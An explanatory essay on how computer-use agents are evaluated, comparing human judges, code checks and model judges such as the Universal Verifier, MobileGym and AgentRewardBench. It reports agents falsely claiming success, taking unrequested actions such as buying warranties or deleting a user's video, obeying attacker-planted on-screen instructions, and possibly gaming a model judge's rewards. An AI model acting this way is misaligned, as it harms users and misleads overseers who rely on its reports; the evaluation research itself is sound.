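With so few tasks, the category scores are imprecise. MMAC-Copilot succeeded on 12 of 19 games tasks, which gives a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true success rates that fit the result) of about 41% to 81%. Changing one verdict would move the games score by more than five percentage points. Even MMAC-Copilot's lead over FRIDAY in games, 12 successes to 6, could be luck, because two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

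The overall lead is more secure. Across all 46 tasks, MMAC-Copilot succeeded on 32 and FRIDAY on 16. The 95% interval for the difference in success rate is about 14 to 51 percentage points. MMAC-Copilot was very probably the better agent on tasks like these, but it is much less certain that it was twice as good. These intervals account only for chance, not for mistakes or bias in the judging.

Song and colleagues describe the appendix as a comprehensive list of VIBench's requests with MMAC-Copilot's result on each, but it has only 30 entries. The agent passed 18 of them, or 60%.

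| Category | Successes in the list | Successes implied by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 6 of 13 | 12 of 19 |
| Recreation (with Steam) | 5 of 8 | 9 of 13, or 11 of 14 if the scores were swapped |
| Office | 7 of 9 | 11 of 14, or 9 of 13 if the scores were swapped |
| Total | 18 of 30 | 32 of 46 |

If the list is merely incomplete, the agent must have passed all six missing game requests despite passing fewer than half of the 13 listed, which is possible but odd. The list may instead come from a different version of the benchmark or a different round of testing. MMAC-Copilot would still look well ahead at 60%, but the other agents' results on the same 30 requests are not public.

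The individual results are more informative than the average. In the games, MMAC-Copilot passed requests that take little more than one well-timed key press, such as firing, using a skill or picking something up. It failed at climbing, fishing and using several characters' skills in turn. This pattern fits the poor spatial understanding and slow responses that Song and colleagues acknowledge.

The comparison with the other two agents, FRIDAY and UFO, also needs some care. FRIDAY did not run on Windows, so Song and colleagues adapted its code themselves. *UFO2* (2025) explains that UFO combines screenshots with UI Automation, a Windows feature that lets programs read one another's buttons and text fields. VIBench deliberately favours applications where such standard interfaces don't work well, which probably deprived UFO of much of its usual information. This is a legitimate test, but the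 results are weak evidence of how the agents compare on ordinary Windows software.

On GAIA, where a program compares each answer with the correct one, MMAC-Copilot led FRIDAY by 1.66 points (25.91% against 24.25%). GAIA tests different abilities, mostly finding and working out answers, so the smaller lead there is no evidence of biased judging on VIBench. But the large lead is on VIBench, for which the developers chose the tasks, the rule and the judges. They repeated each GAIA session three times but do not report any repeats on VIBench.

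### Later use

No later paper appears to have reused VIBench or its judging protocol. UFO's developers tested its successor on two established Windows benchmarks instead. One of them, Windows Agent Arena, has 154 tasks in 15 applications, more than three times as many tasks as VIBench seems to have had.

Later work has also supplied some of the evidence that VIBench lacked. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks that span several applications, uses a model judge for scoring, and two people labelled 100 tasks by hand to check it. Cohen's kappa between their consensus and the model's final verdicts was 0.83. This gives readers some basis for trusting the scores, though it does not measure how well the two people agreed with each other.

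## The case for replacing judges with code or models

Human judging is slow, and neither DeepMind in 2024 nor the MMAC-Copilot paper reported how often the judges were wrong. To replace human judges, some researchers build tasks whose results a program can check, while others have an AI model judge the recording much as a person would.

### Building tasks that code can check

A well-built automatic check gives the same verdict on the same run every time and costs almost no money to rerun. It can also supply the reward in training, when an agent may need verdicts on many thousands of attempts. In *SIMA 2*, the agent earned a reward whenever a program confirmed that it had completed a task. The SIMA Team also ran these programs over its recordings of human play to find more tasks. When a program detected that a player had achieved something, the team made that achievement a new goal and used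 a nearby moment in the game as the starting state.

When a program checks for text on the screen, the right words can appear by accident. One of DeepMind's 2024 tasks was to open the exosuit menu in No Man's Sky, and a program looked for text showing that the agent had done so. An agent that flicked through every menu would pass as soon as the right one appeared. For some tasks in *SIMA 2*, the text therefore has to stay on the screen for several seconds. This catches some of the aimless behaviour that human judges had to catch under the strict rule. It presumably also fails an agent that opens the right menu and promptly closes it.

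Commercial phone apps are harder to test than games. A program usually can't read the balance in a payment app, researchers can't easily return an account to its earlier state, and a mistake may send real money or a real message. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids these problems by using a simulated phone that runs in a web browser. It has 28 simulated apps, 12 of them modelled on everyday commercial ones. Everything an agent can change is stored as structured text, which a program can read, edit, copy and restore.

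The check compares the phone's state before and after a run. Suppose the instruction is to send Anna a message. The check looks for the new message in Anna's conversation, then lists anything else that has changed. If the agent also messaged Ben, that is a side effect, a lasting change that the user did not ask for. A judge who has only the recording might miss it, and cannot detect a change that never appears on the screen.

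Wu and colleagues tested nine agents on 256 tasks and found unexpected side effects in 4.7% to 14.5% of runs, depending on the agent. More capable agents did not always cause fewer side effects. Qwen3.6-Plus had the third-highest success rate, 45.7%, but the most side effects, while UI-Venus-1.5-8B succeeded in only 15.4% of runs and left side effects in 7.7%. One server can run all 256 tasks in about six minutes, far faster than a team of human judges could review them.

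Success on a simulated phone may not carry over to a real one. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained a small model in the simulator and ran it on a real phone, using 59 tasks on which it had shown some ability in simulation. Training raised its success rate on these tasks from 32.2% to 72.9% on the real phone and from 33.9% to 76.7% in the simulator. The simulated apps are evidently close enough to the real ones for an agent to learn useful skills from them.

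### What fixed rules miss

The main drawback of this approach is limited coverage. Wu and colleagues had to rebuild each app before they could test anything in it, and they reproduced only its main uses. Their simulated phone has no live recommendations or fraud checks, for example. When they asked agents to write a Reddit post on a real phone, the community required a tag that training in the simulator had not covered. The trained model identified the missing tag, but the untrained one pressed the disabled "Post" button until it ran out of steps.

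Rigid rules also reject correct work. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on the web. The study collected 1,302 runs from five benchmarks, by agents built on four AI models. Six experts decided whether each run had succeeded, and the study compared their verdicts with those of the benchmarks' own rules.

The precision of a check or judge is the share of the runs it passes that really succeeded, and its recall is the share of real successes that it passes. The rules had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%, so they rejected nearly half of the successes. For example, one task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepted only the park's name, so it rejected an agent's full-sentence answer that named Acadia National Park.

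Such errors also reversed a ranking on the WebArena benchmark. The experts gave an agent built on GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3% and one built on Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. Under the rules, the rates were 25.6% and 29.5%, which put the Qwen2.5-VL agent ahead.

Better rules can fix part of this. On WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in workplace software, every run that the rules passed was a real success. Wu and colleagues avoid the Acadia problem by having agents enter answers in a form with separate fields for text, numbers and choices. The program then doesn't have to find the answer in a sentence, but the agent has to fill in the form correctly. On 12 tasks, the untrained model scored 2.1% with the form in the simulator and 25.0% with free-text answers on the real phone. Some of that gap exists because the researchers picked tasks that the untrained model rarely passed in the simulator. After training,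 the scores were 79.2% in the simulator and 83.3% on the phone.

### Letting a model judge the recording

A model judge needs no new program for each task, and it can accept a correct answer in any wording. An early and influential example was the judge for WebVoyager, a 2024 web agent. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that this judge, a version of GPT-4, received all the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the list of actions. It agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, about as well as people agreed with one another.

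WebVoyager's judge relied on the agent's final answer, which could be false, and long runs gave it more screenshots than it could handle. WebJudge (2025) first lists the key points of the task, rates each screenshot for relevance, and then judges the run from the few most relevant ones and the full list of actions. In a direct comparison, WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time, against 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge.

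Lù and colleagues tested 12 model judges on their expert-labelled runs. The most precise judge used GPT-4o and had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. The table applies these figures to a set of runs with 100 real successes.

| Scored by | Real successes passed | Failures passed | Successes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rules | 56 | 11 | 67 |
| GPT-4o judge | 83 | 36 | 119 |

The rules underrated the agents, while the model overrated them. Many of the model's mistakes came from accepting the agent's claims. In one run, the user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent found the right cereal but never bought it, yet the judge wrote that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" it. In another, the agent opened the wrong product page but stated in its reasoning that it was the right one, and a judge without screenshots accepted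 this claim.

The models in that test date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 70% figure is not a lasting limit on model judges. The test still showed that a judge should check an agent's claims against the screen.

### The Universal Verifier

Checking those claims was the main purpose of the Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the company Browserbase published in April 2026. It splits the judging of a web task into stages, each carried out by an AI model:

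1. The model reads the instruction, without seeing the run, and writes a rubric, a list of criteria worth a certain number of points each.
2. It scores the rubric from the agent's actions and statements alone.
3. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the most relevant few per criterion.
4. It extracts the evidence from those screenshots and scores the rubric again. If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot counts.
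5. It looks through the run for side effects that the rubric did not anticipate.
6. It decides whether the run succeeded and, if anything went wrong, identifies the step.

The model writes the rubric before it sees the run because an earlier version wrote and scored the rubric in one step, and tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. Its rubrics also tended to include requirements that weren't in the task. In one task, the agent had to find a concert on Eventbrite and then songs by the performers on Spotify. The old rubric deducted points for missing ticket information and web links, so the run earned 5 of 9 points and failed. A rubric limited to the request gave the same run 5 of 6 points, enough to pass. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics account for about half of the verifier's gains in agreement with people.

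The third stage is a compromise between two older methods. A model that receives every screenshot of a long run can overlook the one that matters, while a model that receives only the last few may miss something that happened in the middle. Sorting screenshots by criterion lets the model examine a few images closely for each question, which helps it catch small errors. In one run, for example, the agent reported that an image-captioning system had improved on earlier results by 6.2%, but the figure in the research summary on its screen was 2.8%.

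The verifier reports two scores. The process score measures how well the agent worked, and equals the points earned divided by the points available. Criteria that don't apply are left out of both totals. For example, if the task is to find the price of a window seat on a direct flight and there is no direct flight, the agent loses no points for not reporting a price. The outcome score is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

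Scoring process and outcome separately distinguishes an agent's mistakes from obstacles that no agent could have overcome, which a single verdict can't do. For example, an agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page can have a perfect process score and a failed outcome.

The verifier checks for side effects in a separate stage because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong. One agent, asked to compare the cost of shipping a car part from two shops, also put the part in the shopping cart. Under the verifier's guidelines, an unrequested change like this almost always makes the outcome a failure but removes only part of the process score. Earlier model judges were poor at finding side effects. In Lù and colleagues' tests, only about 7% of the side effects reported by a judge using GPT-4o mini were real.

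### How well the verifier agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with human outcome labels on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators managed by Browserbase labelled 106. The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the verifier marked as successful, and the false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it marked as failed.

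| Judge and underlying model | Kappa (Microsoft / Browserbase) | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

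The verifier almost never passed a run that people had judged a failure. This is a large improvement, and it matters most when developers use the verdicts to train agents. However, the verifier also rejected about a third of the runs that people had accepted. If an agent truly succeeded in 60 of 100 runs, a verifier with error rates like those on the Microsoft set would give it a score of about 41%.

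This makes the verifier's success rates hard to take at face value. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the benchmark's own judge gave Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6%, while the Universal Verifier gave it 37.9%. If the verifier made errors there at the same rates as on either labelled set, the true figure would be about 49% to 55%, so the older judge was too generous and the verifier was probably too harsh.

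The developers used the Microsoft set to improve the verifier, so its kappa of 0.64 was measured on runs that had shaped its design. The rates imply that only 59 of those runs were failures, too few to establish a false positive rate as low as 1%. Even a judge that passed none of the 59 could have a true false positive rate of up to about 5%.

The kappa of 0.58 was measured against labels that the Browserbase annotators confirmed or changed after seeing the verifier's verdict. Against the labels they gave beforehand, kappa was 0.39, and the verifier rejected 62% of the runs they had accepted. Before seeing the verdicts, two annotators agreed with each other more closely, with a kappa of 0.57. Rosset and colleagues' conclusion that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other therefore holds only for the later labels.

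The developers credit the verifier's design for its advantage, because switching the older judges to GPT-5.2 improved them only modestly overall. Their other tests suggest that the model also mattered a great deal. When the Universal Verifier ran entirely on GPT-4o, its kappa on the Microsoft set was 0.53, higher than either older judge's with any model in the table, but its false positive rate was 36%. The verifier's stages improved agreement in general, but the very low false positive rate seems to have also required a more cautious model.

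### Learning from video alone

The Universal Verifier takes the agent's actions and statements as input, as well as its screenshots. The model in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026; a different team from MMAC-Copilot's) receives only the instruction and a video made of one screenshot per step, which is close to what SIMA's human judges saw. The agent's reasoning can't mislead this model into a false verdict, and the same model can judge agents that record their actions in different ways.

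The team trained it on about 53,000 videos, each with an instruction and a verdict. About 30,000 came from collections of mostly successful demonstrations, so the team had to create failures. They showed GPT-5.2 part of a successful run and asked it to write a believable instruction that the run did not fulfil and to identify the step where the mismatch became clear. People then checked the results. The other 23,000 videos came from 30 agents attempting OSWorld tasks, and the benchmark's automatic checks supplied their verdicts.

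Long videos of computer screens take a lot of computation to process and are mostly repetitive, so the model drops large plain areas, such as an empty background, and any part of the screen that has hardly changed since the model last kept a copy of it. It keeps a newly ticked box because the box differs from the earlier image.

The finished model has 8 billion parameters, which is small for this task. It judged 84.7% of test videos correctly and recognised 87.7% of the successes. On the same test, GPT-5.2 judged 75.0% correctly and recognised 66.5% of the successes. This is good evidence that a model trained on the right examples can beat a much more general one. It is weaker evidence that the model can replace a careful person, because a run paired with the wrong instruction may be easier to spot than an agent's near miss. The model may also have learned to repeat the mistakes of OSWorld's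 checks.

### Does an elaborate judge do better?

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, August 2026) compared six ways of building a model judge, each with five underlying models. It used 931 runs from six phone benchmarks, with each run labelled by two to four people. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

The best result came from the simplest design, a judge that receives the instruction, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run, and decides in one step. It beat the five more specialised methods with three of the five models and came within 1.2 percentage points of the best method with the other two. More screenshots did not always help. At roughly equal cost, GPT-5-mini was right 91.2% of the time with 16 fairly clear screenshots and 86.6% with 192 blurry ones.

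This seems to contradict the Universal Verifier's developers, who found that careful design helped. But the comparison did not include the Universal Verifier, and it used phone tasks rather than web tasks. Bad design also mattered a good deal in Wang and colleagues' results. Two weak methods, one of which looked only at the last screen, accounted for much of the variation. Among the other four methods, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. These results suggest that a judge needs to see enough of the run, and that extra stages are worth adding only if a test shows that they help.

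The type of error depended on the model. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of the five specialised methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 errors were successful runs that the judge rejected, often because it focused on the final screen and missed that the agent had finished earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of 78 were failed runs that the judge accepted, often because it overlooked a condition such as "nearest" or accepted half-finished work. Two teams could therefore report the same accuracy even if one team's judge mostly rejects successful runs and the other's mostly accepts failed ones.

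For ranking agents, an accurate judge may be good enough. The best judge's success rates for 24 combinations of agent and benchmark had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ones. For training, small differences in accuracy appeared to matter more. Wang and colleagues trained the same agent on a set of Android tasks four times, changing only the source of the reward:

| Source of the reward | Agreement with human labels | Agent's best success rate |
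|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.8% | 39.9% |

This supports the case for code, but the comparison favoured code because one agent had been trained with the same automatic check that measured the final success rates.

Wu and colleagues found a similar error rate when they checked 118 real-phone runs by hand. Qwen3.6-Plus had misjudged 12, passing eight failures and failing four successes. GPT-5.4 also misjudged 12, though not all the same ones. Both models were right about 90% of the time. The comparable figure for Wang and colleagues' human annotators is about 94%. Two of them agreed in 88.4% of cases, which implies that accuracy for each if they made mistakes independently.

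### A judge for worlds that code cannot read

Model judges have a clear advantage over code where there is no stored state to check. In *SIMA 2*, the agent also practised in Genie 3, a system that generates a virtual world frame by frame from a description. A program can't look up whether the agent has reached a red mushroom, because the world consists of generated images, with no list of objects and their positions. Gemini could still score the video.

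The SIMA Team tested the same method in ASKA, a game the agent had not trained on. At first, the agent reached Gemini's pass mark of 50 out of 100 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it passed 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced players. But Gemini provided both the training rewards and the scores that showed the improvement. An agent could raise such scores partly by learning what Gemini rewards.

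Better evidence came when team members guided the agent through ASKA themselves, after it had practised on goals that Gemini set. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This shows that the practice taught it real skills, but not how often Gemini's individual verdicts were right, and the main text of *SIMA 2* gives no figure for that.

### The human labels behind the models

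Defenders of human judging can reply that people are still involved. The SIMA Team tuned Gemini's scoring to human preferences. The Universal Verifier's lead developer spent three weeks on 32 experiments, comparing the results with human labels. Lù et al. and Wang et al. ranked model judges by how well their judgments matched people's. If the people were wrong, their errors affect both the judge's design and the test of whether it works.

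Rosset and colleagues found signs of such errors in AgentRewardBench. One of their experts reviewed 30 runs that the benchmark's annotators had marked as successes and judged eight to be failures. In one, the user wanted the item whose picture was a screenshot of a desktop computer, but the agent opened a listing with a screenshot from a phone. Some of the eight disagreements may reflect a stricter standard rather than an oversight, since the expert followed the Universal Verifier's guidelines.

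Even so, errors on this scale could reverse a comparison between judges. If 8 in 30 of all the benchmark's labelled successes were really failures, a perfect judge would reject them, and each rejection would count as a mistake. The perfect judge's measured recall would be about 73%, below the GPT-4o judge's 83.1%.

More labels would not solve this if annotators keep making the same mistake. Random errors tend to cancel out over many runs, but if people regularly overlook a missing purchase or a wrong number, a model tuned to agree with them will learn to overlook it too. Automatic checks have the same problem, because a person decided that only the exact words "Acadia National Park" would count.

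A model can also expose mistakes in the labels, which limits the reply. The Browserbase annotators changed about one in six of their outcome verdicts after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure.

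## Whether irrelevant actions should count against the agent

Two judges who notice everything in a recording can still reach different verdicts if they disagree about whether a stray click matters. SIMA's strict rule and MMAC-Copilot's outcome-only rule lead to opposite verdicts in such cases, but both treat irrelevant actions as a single category. Irrelevant actions include at least four kinds of behaviour, and there are good reasons to score them differently.

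### Four kinds of irrelevant action

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular kettle from an online shop.

- **Harmless detour:** the agent opens the page of today's offers, closes it and then buys the kettle. The extra step changes nothing.
- **Exploration:** the agent opens two wrong menus before it finds the form for the delivery address. Neither menu was necessary in hindsight, but the agent had no way of knowing that.
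- **Side effect:** the agent adds a two-year warranty to the order.
- **Action after completion:** the agent buys the kettle and then starts looking at toasters.

The categories can overlap because detours and exploration are defined by their purpose, side effects by their consequences, and actions after completion by their timing. If an agent buys a kettle and then signs the user up for a newsletter, the signup is both a side effect and an action after completion.

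| What the agent does | Strict rule | Outcome-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the offers, then buys the kettle | Failure | Success |
| Searches two menus for the address form, then buys the kettle | Depends on whether the judge considers the search irrelevant | Success |
| Adds a warranty, then buys both | Failure | Success |
| Buys the kettle, then looks at toasters | Success | Success |
| Buys the kettle, then signs the user up for a newsletter | Success | Success |

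The strict rule covers only what the agent does before it completes the task, regardless of harm. A judge who applies it literally therefore fails the agent that glanced at the offers before finishing and passes the one that signed the user up for a newsletter afterward.

Exploration is the hardest kind of irrelevant action to judge from a recording, because the recording shows the agent's clicks but not its reasons. An agent that opens the wrong menu by mistake can produce the same video as one that opens it to look for a button.

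### What strict judging did to human players

The best evidence on the strict rule comes from the No Man's Sky comparison by Abi Raad and colleagues, in which judges held experienced players to the same rules as the agent without knowing they were watching people. The players scored 60%, the agent 34%, and the version of the agent without language 11%. Some tasks, such as "use the analysis visor to identify new animals", were demanding, but the players knew the game from helping to produce the training data.

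Abi Raad and colleagues attribute the low human score to hard tasks and stringent judging. Some players appear to have failed only because they did something unnecessary before completing the task. In one case, a player went through the starship menu before recharging the mining beam. In another, a player told to mine oxygen switched to the game's analysis mode after scanning.

These failures count against the rule's validity, meaning how well it measures what the testers want to know. For SIMA, that was whether an agent follows language. An experienced player who opens the wrong menu and then recharges the mining beam has plainly understood the instruction, so a test of understanding should not fail that player. Failing the player is correct only if the test is meant to measure whether someone does what was asked and nothing else.

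Abi Raad and colleagues do not break down the 40% of human attempts that failed, so it isn't clear how much this lowered the human score. If detours alone caused a quarter of the failures, players would have scored 70% under the outcome-only rule, and if they caused half, 80%. The agent's score would also have risen, by an unknown amount. The agent reached 57% of the human success rate under the strict rule, and that figure could rise or fall under a more lenient one.

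The low score of the agent without language isn't enough to justify the rule, because a rule that is good at catching agents that don't understand could still reject many attempts by people who do.

### What the outcome-only rule lets through

A more obvious flaw in the outcome-only rule is that if the user wanted only a product and the agent also buys a warranty, the judge must pass the run because the agent reached the goal. Rosset and colleagues use this example in the guidelines for their Universal Verifier, and assume that a reasonable user would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6 but not for buying the warranty. They did not survey users, but the assumption is hard to dispute when the user has to pay for the warranty or spend time cancelling it.

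MMAC-Copilot's developers argued that the outcome matters more than the process in practical use. That is a good reason to ignore a detour, but also a reason to count the warranty against the agent, because the charge to the user's account is part of the outcome. Their formal definition would be better if it also required that the final state not differ from the initial one in other ways the user would object to.

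The Universal Verifier roughly follows this principle when it marks the outcome as failed for nearly any side effect. Its list of agent errors has no specific entry for steps that were merely unnecessary, so it normally doesn't penalize harmless ones.

Wu and colleagues apply a similar principle in code. MobileGym compares the phone's state before and after a run. This separates most detours from side effects without anyone having to guess what the agent intended, because opening and closing a menu normally leaves the state unchanged. The comparison could miss a change that the agent made and then reversed, such as sending a message and deleting it, even though the recipient might already have read the message on a real phone.

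How often side effects occur depends heavily on the tasks and the method of counting:

| | MobileGym | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Everyday phone tasks in a simulator | Web tasks |
| What counts | Any unexpected change in the phone's state | Unrequested changes with material consequences |
| Evidence | The stored state | Screenshots and the agent's actions |
| Frequency | 4.7 to 14.5 runs in 100 | 0.2 to 2 errors per 100 runs |

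The verifier also counts related errors, such as swapping one product for another or making a purchase without permission, in separate categories, which lowers its count of side effects. MobileGym's figures include runs that failed anyway. One small model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, left side effects in 10.0% of its runs but succeeded in only 9.4%, so some of the side effects must have come from failed runs. The share of successes that a stricter judge would overturn is therefore unknown. On phone tasks, though, side effects are common enough that a test should not ignore them.

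### Actions after the task is done

Neither 2024 rule deals properly with an agent that finishes the task and keeps acting. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the user asks for a video's subtitles to be saved as a separate file. The agent extracts them, checks the new file and then deletes the original video. Ning and colleagues consider the requested task complete. A judge who agrees would have to pass the run under both rules, because the agent deleted the video after reaching the goal and the subtitle file still exists.

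DeepMind's *SIMA 2* addresses part of this problem by limiting how many actions the agent may take after completing some of the automatically scored tasks. The SIMA Team wanted to know whether the agent recognises that it has finished, and whether a user could give it one instruction after another. An agent that reaches a campfire and keeps walking may be out of sight of it when the user gives the next instruction. The team also included moments of inactivity in some training examples so that the agent would learn to stay still after finishing.

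Code can easily enforce a limit on the number of actions, but that number doesn't measure harm. Deleting the video took one command, so a limit of several actions would have allowed it. Looking at ten toasters might exceed the limit without doing any damage.

Wu and colleagues measured how often an agent reached the goal but carried on until the simulator cut it off. This happened in 0.2% to 0.9% of runs, depending on the agent. The figure excludes runs in which the agent took a few extra actions and then stopped, so it understates how often agents do more than they need to. Agents made the opposite mistake far more often, declaring that they had finished without having succeeded in 15.9% to 39.6% of runs.

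When Wu and colleagues trained an agent, a run that reached the goal kept at most 80% of its reward if it left a side effect and at most 50% if it never stopped. A side effect such as messaging the wrong person could therefore reduce the reward less than failing to stop. Few users would rank the two mistakes that way, though the penalties may be a sensible way to teach an agent when to finish.

### Whether people agree on what is irrelevant

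SIMA's published rules do not define an irrelevant action, which leaves a lot to each judge. Ning and colleagues tested whether a definition helps. Their benchmark consists of 2,264 individual actions from 558 runs on computers and the web. An action counts as on-task if it meets three conditions:

- It serves the user's instruction and not, for example, a command that an attacker has hidden in a web page.
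- It has no unauthorised or undesired consequences.
- It can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task, directly or indirectly.

An action doesn't have to be efficient or successful to meet these conditions. The guidelines allow exploration, attempts to correct a mistake and ordinary finishing steps, such as closing a tab. Annotators should normally accept an action if it could plausibly help the user. Most exploration that the strict rule might penalise therefore counts as on-task, but opening an unrelated application does not.

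Three annotators labelled each action independently, as on-task or as one of three kinds of off-task action. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.84. Fleiss' kappa works like Cohen's but allows for more than two annotators:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the average share of pairs of annotators who chose the same label, and Pₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how common each label is. Based on the final label counts, Pₑ is about 0.39. If the published kappa covers all four labels, two annotators chose the same label about 90% of the time.

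This is strong agreement, but the actions were probably easier to classify than those in an ordinary test. Another annotator had already removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on empty space. Of the 1,000 off-task actions, 562 followed malicious instructions that researchers had planted on the screen. Only 158 of the other 438 came from runs on existing benchmarks. The rest seem to have come from runs into which Ning and colleagues inserted a harmful action, as with the deleted video. The annotators could also consider one action at a time, with the full history of the run and the screens before and after the action.

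Two details are more useful than the kappa for choosing a rule. Harmful actions made up only about a sixth of the 158, so a judge who failed a run for any off-task action would mostly be penalising harmless ones. When the annotators disagreed, it was mainly about how serious the harm was. People may agree more easily that an agent did something it shouldn't have than on whether it was bad enough to fail the run.

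AI models can be much too strict about relevance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model, an older detection method called InferAct caught 96% of the off-task actions, but only 48% of the actions it flagged were off-task. This was barely better than flagging everything, since 44% of all actions in the benchmark were off-task. Ning and colleagues' own method caught 74% with the same model, and 88% of the actions it flagged were off-task.

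### Recording three answers instead of one

For each recording, a judge could note whether the agent reached the goal, whether it left a side effect, and whether it took unnecessary steps. If the judge also marked when each irrelevant action happened, researchers could calculate a score under either 2024 rule, or a new one, without paying anyone to watch the recording again.

The choice of rule can change which agent comes first. In this hypothetical test, all the side effects happen before the agent reaches the goal:

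| Result of 100 runs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal directly | 50 | 55 |
| Reached it after a harmless detour | 15 | 2 |
| Reached it but left a side effect | 0 | 13 |
| Did not reach the goal | 35 | 30 |
| **Score under the outcome-only rule** | 65% | 70% |
| **Score under the strict rule** | 50% | 55% |
| **Score if only side effects fail a successful run** | 65% | 57% |

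Agent B wins under both 2024 rules, although most users would probably prefer Agent A. Separate answers would show why, but a single score can't, even on a finer scale. For example, Gemini's scores for SIMA 2's practice attempts combined completion with directedness, so a middling score could mean a finished task with a detour or a direct but incomplete attempt.

The main drawback is extra work for the judges, who would have to watch each recording to the end and check for more than whether the agent reached the goal. They would also miss side effects that never appear on screen, so the second question works best alongside a check of the application's state where possible.

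Answers about unnecessary steps may also be less reliable than answers about outcomes. Rosset and colleagues had pairs of annotators judge both the outcome of each run and the quality of the agent's process. The annotators agreed on 79.6% of outcome verdicts and 72.8% of process verdicts, with kappas of 0.57 and 0.45. The comparison covered only 103 runs, and process quality includes more than efficiency, but the result suggests that process is harder to judge.

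Counting steps doesn't require a judge's opinion, but the counts can mislead. In Wu and colleagues' tests, successful runs averaged 7.9 steps for Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct and 13.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller model was not necessarily more efficient, because it succeeded on few tasks beyond the easiest ones, which probably needed fewer steps. A fair comparison would include only tasks that both agents completed.

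### Choosing a rule for the purpose

When an agent acts on a user's real accounts and files, the evidence supports failing a run for a serious side effect, whenever it happens, and ignoring harmless detours and exploration. Testers still have to decide what counts as serious, preferably with examples for the judges, because Ning and colleagues' annotators disagreed most about this.

A test of whether an agent understands language has a better reason to penalise early irrelevant actions, because an agent that tries everything will sometimes reach the goal by accident. The human failures in No Man's Sky suggest that such a test should at least exempt a reasonable search for the right control. It should also report the outcome-only score, so readers can see how much the penalty changes the result.

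Efficiency is more a matter of preference, and no experiment can determine how many points to deduct for a wasted click. A few wasted clicks hardly matter to someone who leaves an agent to work overnight, but they matter to a player who is waiting to give the next instruction, and to a developer who doesn't want training to reinforce them.

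## How well a judge must know the application

Abi Raad and colleagues required SIMA's judges to have at least 16 hours of experience in the game, and Song and colleagues required MMAC-Copilot's judges to have at least 20 hours in the application. Neither paper gives a reason for its threshold, compares judges above it with judges below it, or explains how judges' hours were checked. SIMA's judges had often played over several weeks, so even if they judged well, that would not show that 16 hours is enough.

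### What experience helps a judge to see

Anyone can judge SIMA's task "turn left", but some tasks require knowledge of the game. In No Man's Sky, to judge whether an agent has compared the crafting costs of antimatter and antimatter housing, a person has to know that these are two separate items, which screen shows the cost of each, and what that screen looks like. The agent acts only through the keyboard and mouse, so it presumably completes the task by bringing up both costs. Even an experienced player has to decide whether half a second on each screen counts as comparing them.

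Some instructions are harder to judge than they sound. "Look at a planet" can involve steering a spaceship, though it sounds as simple as "turn left". One of MMAC-Copilot's requests in Genshin Impact is "Pick up the Divine Eye", which means little to a judge who doesn't know what the object looks like.

Judging most of MMAC-Copilot's office and recreation requests requires no such knowledge. The results of requests like "Turn on camera" and "Open docuseries in Netflix" are visible on the screen. A careful newcomer could probably judge nearly all of the 17 requests in these two categories, out of 30 listed, after seeing one correct example. The 20-hour threshold therefore matters mainly for the 13 game requests.

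Experience can also help a judge recognise an unusual but valid way of doing a task. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), which proposes a model judge that can interact with the computer, gives examples of successful runs that a benchmark's scripts rejected. In one, the agent changed Chrome's language to Korean with typed commands instead of the settings menu. In another, the agent had to name a photo after the mountain in it. The script accepted "Huashan Mountain.jpg" but not the agent's "Mount Huashan.jpg".

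A person could make the same mistakes as the scripts, and more hours using Chrome would not prevent them. Avoiding the first mistake requires some knowledge of the command line, and avoiding the second requires general knowledge about a Chinese mountain, so a minimum level of expertise in the application would not test for either.

### Why hours are a weak measure

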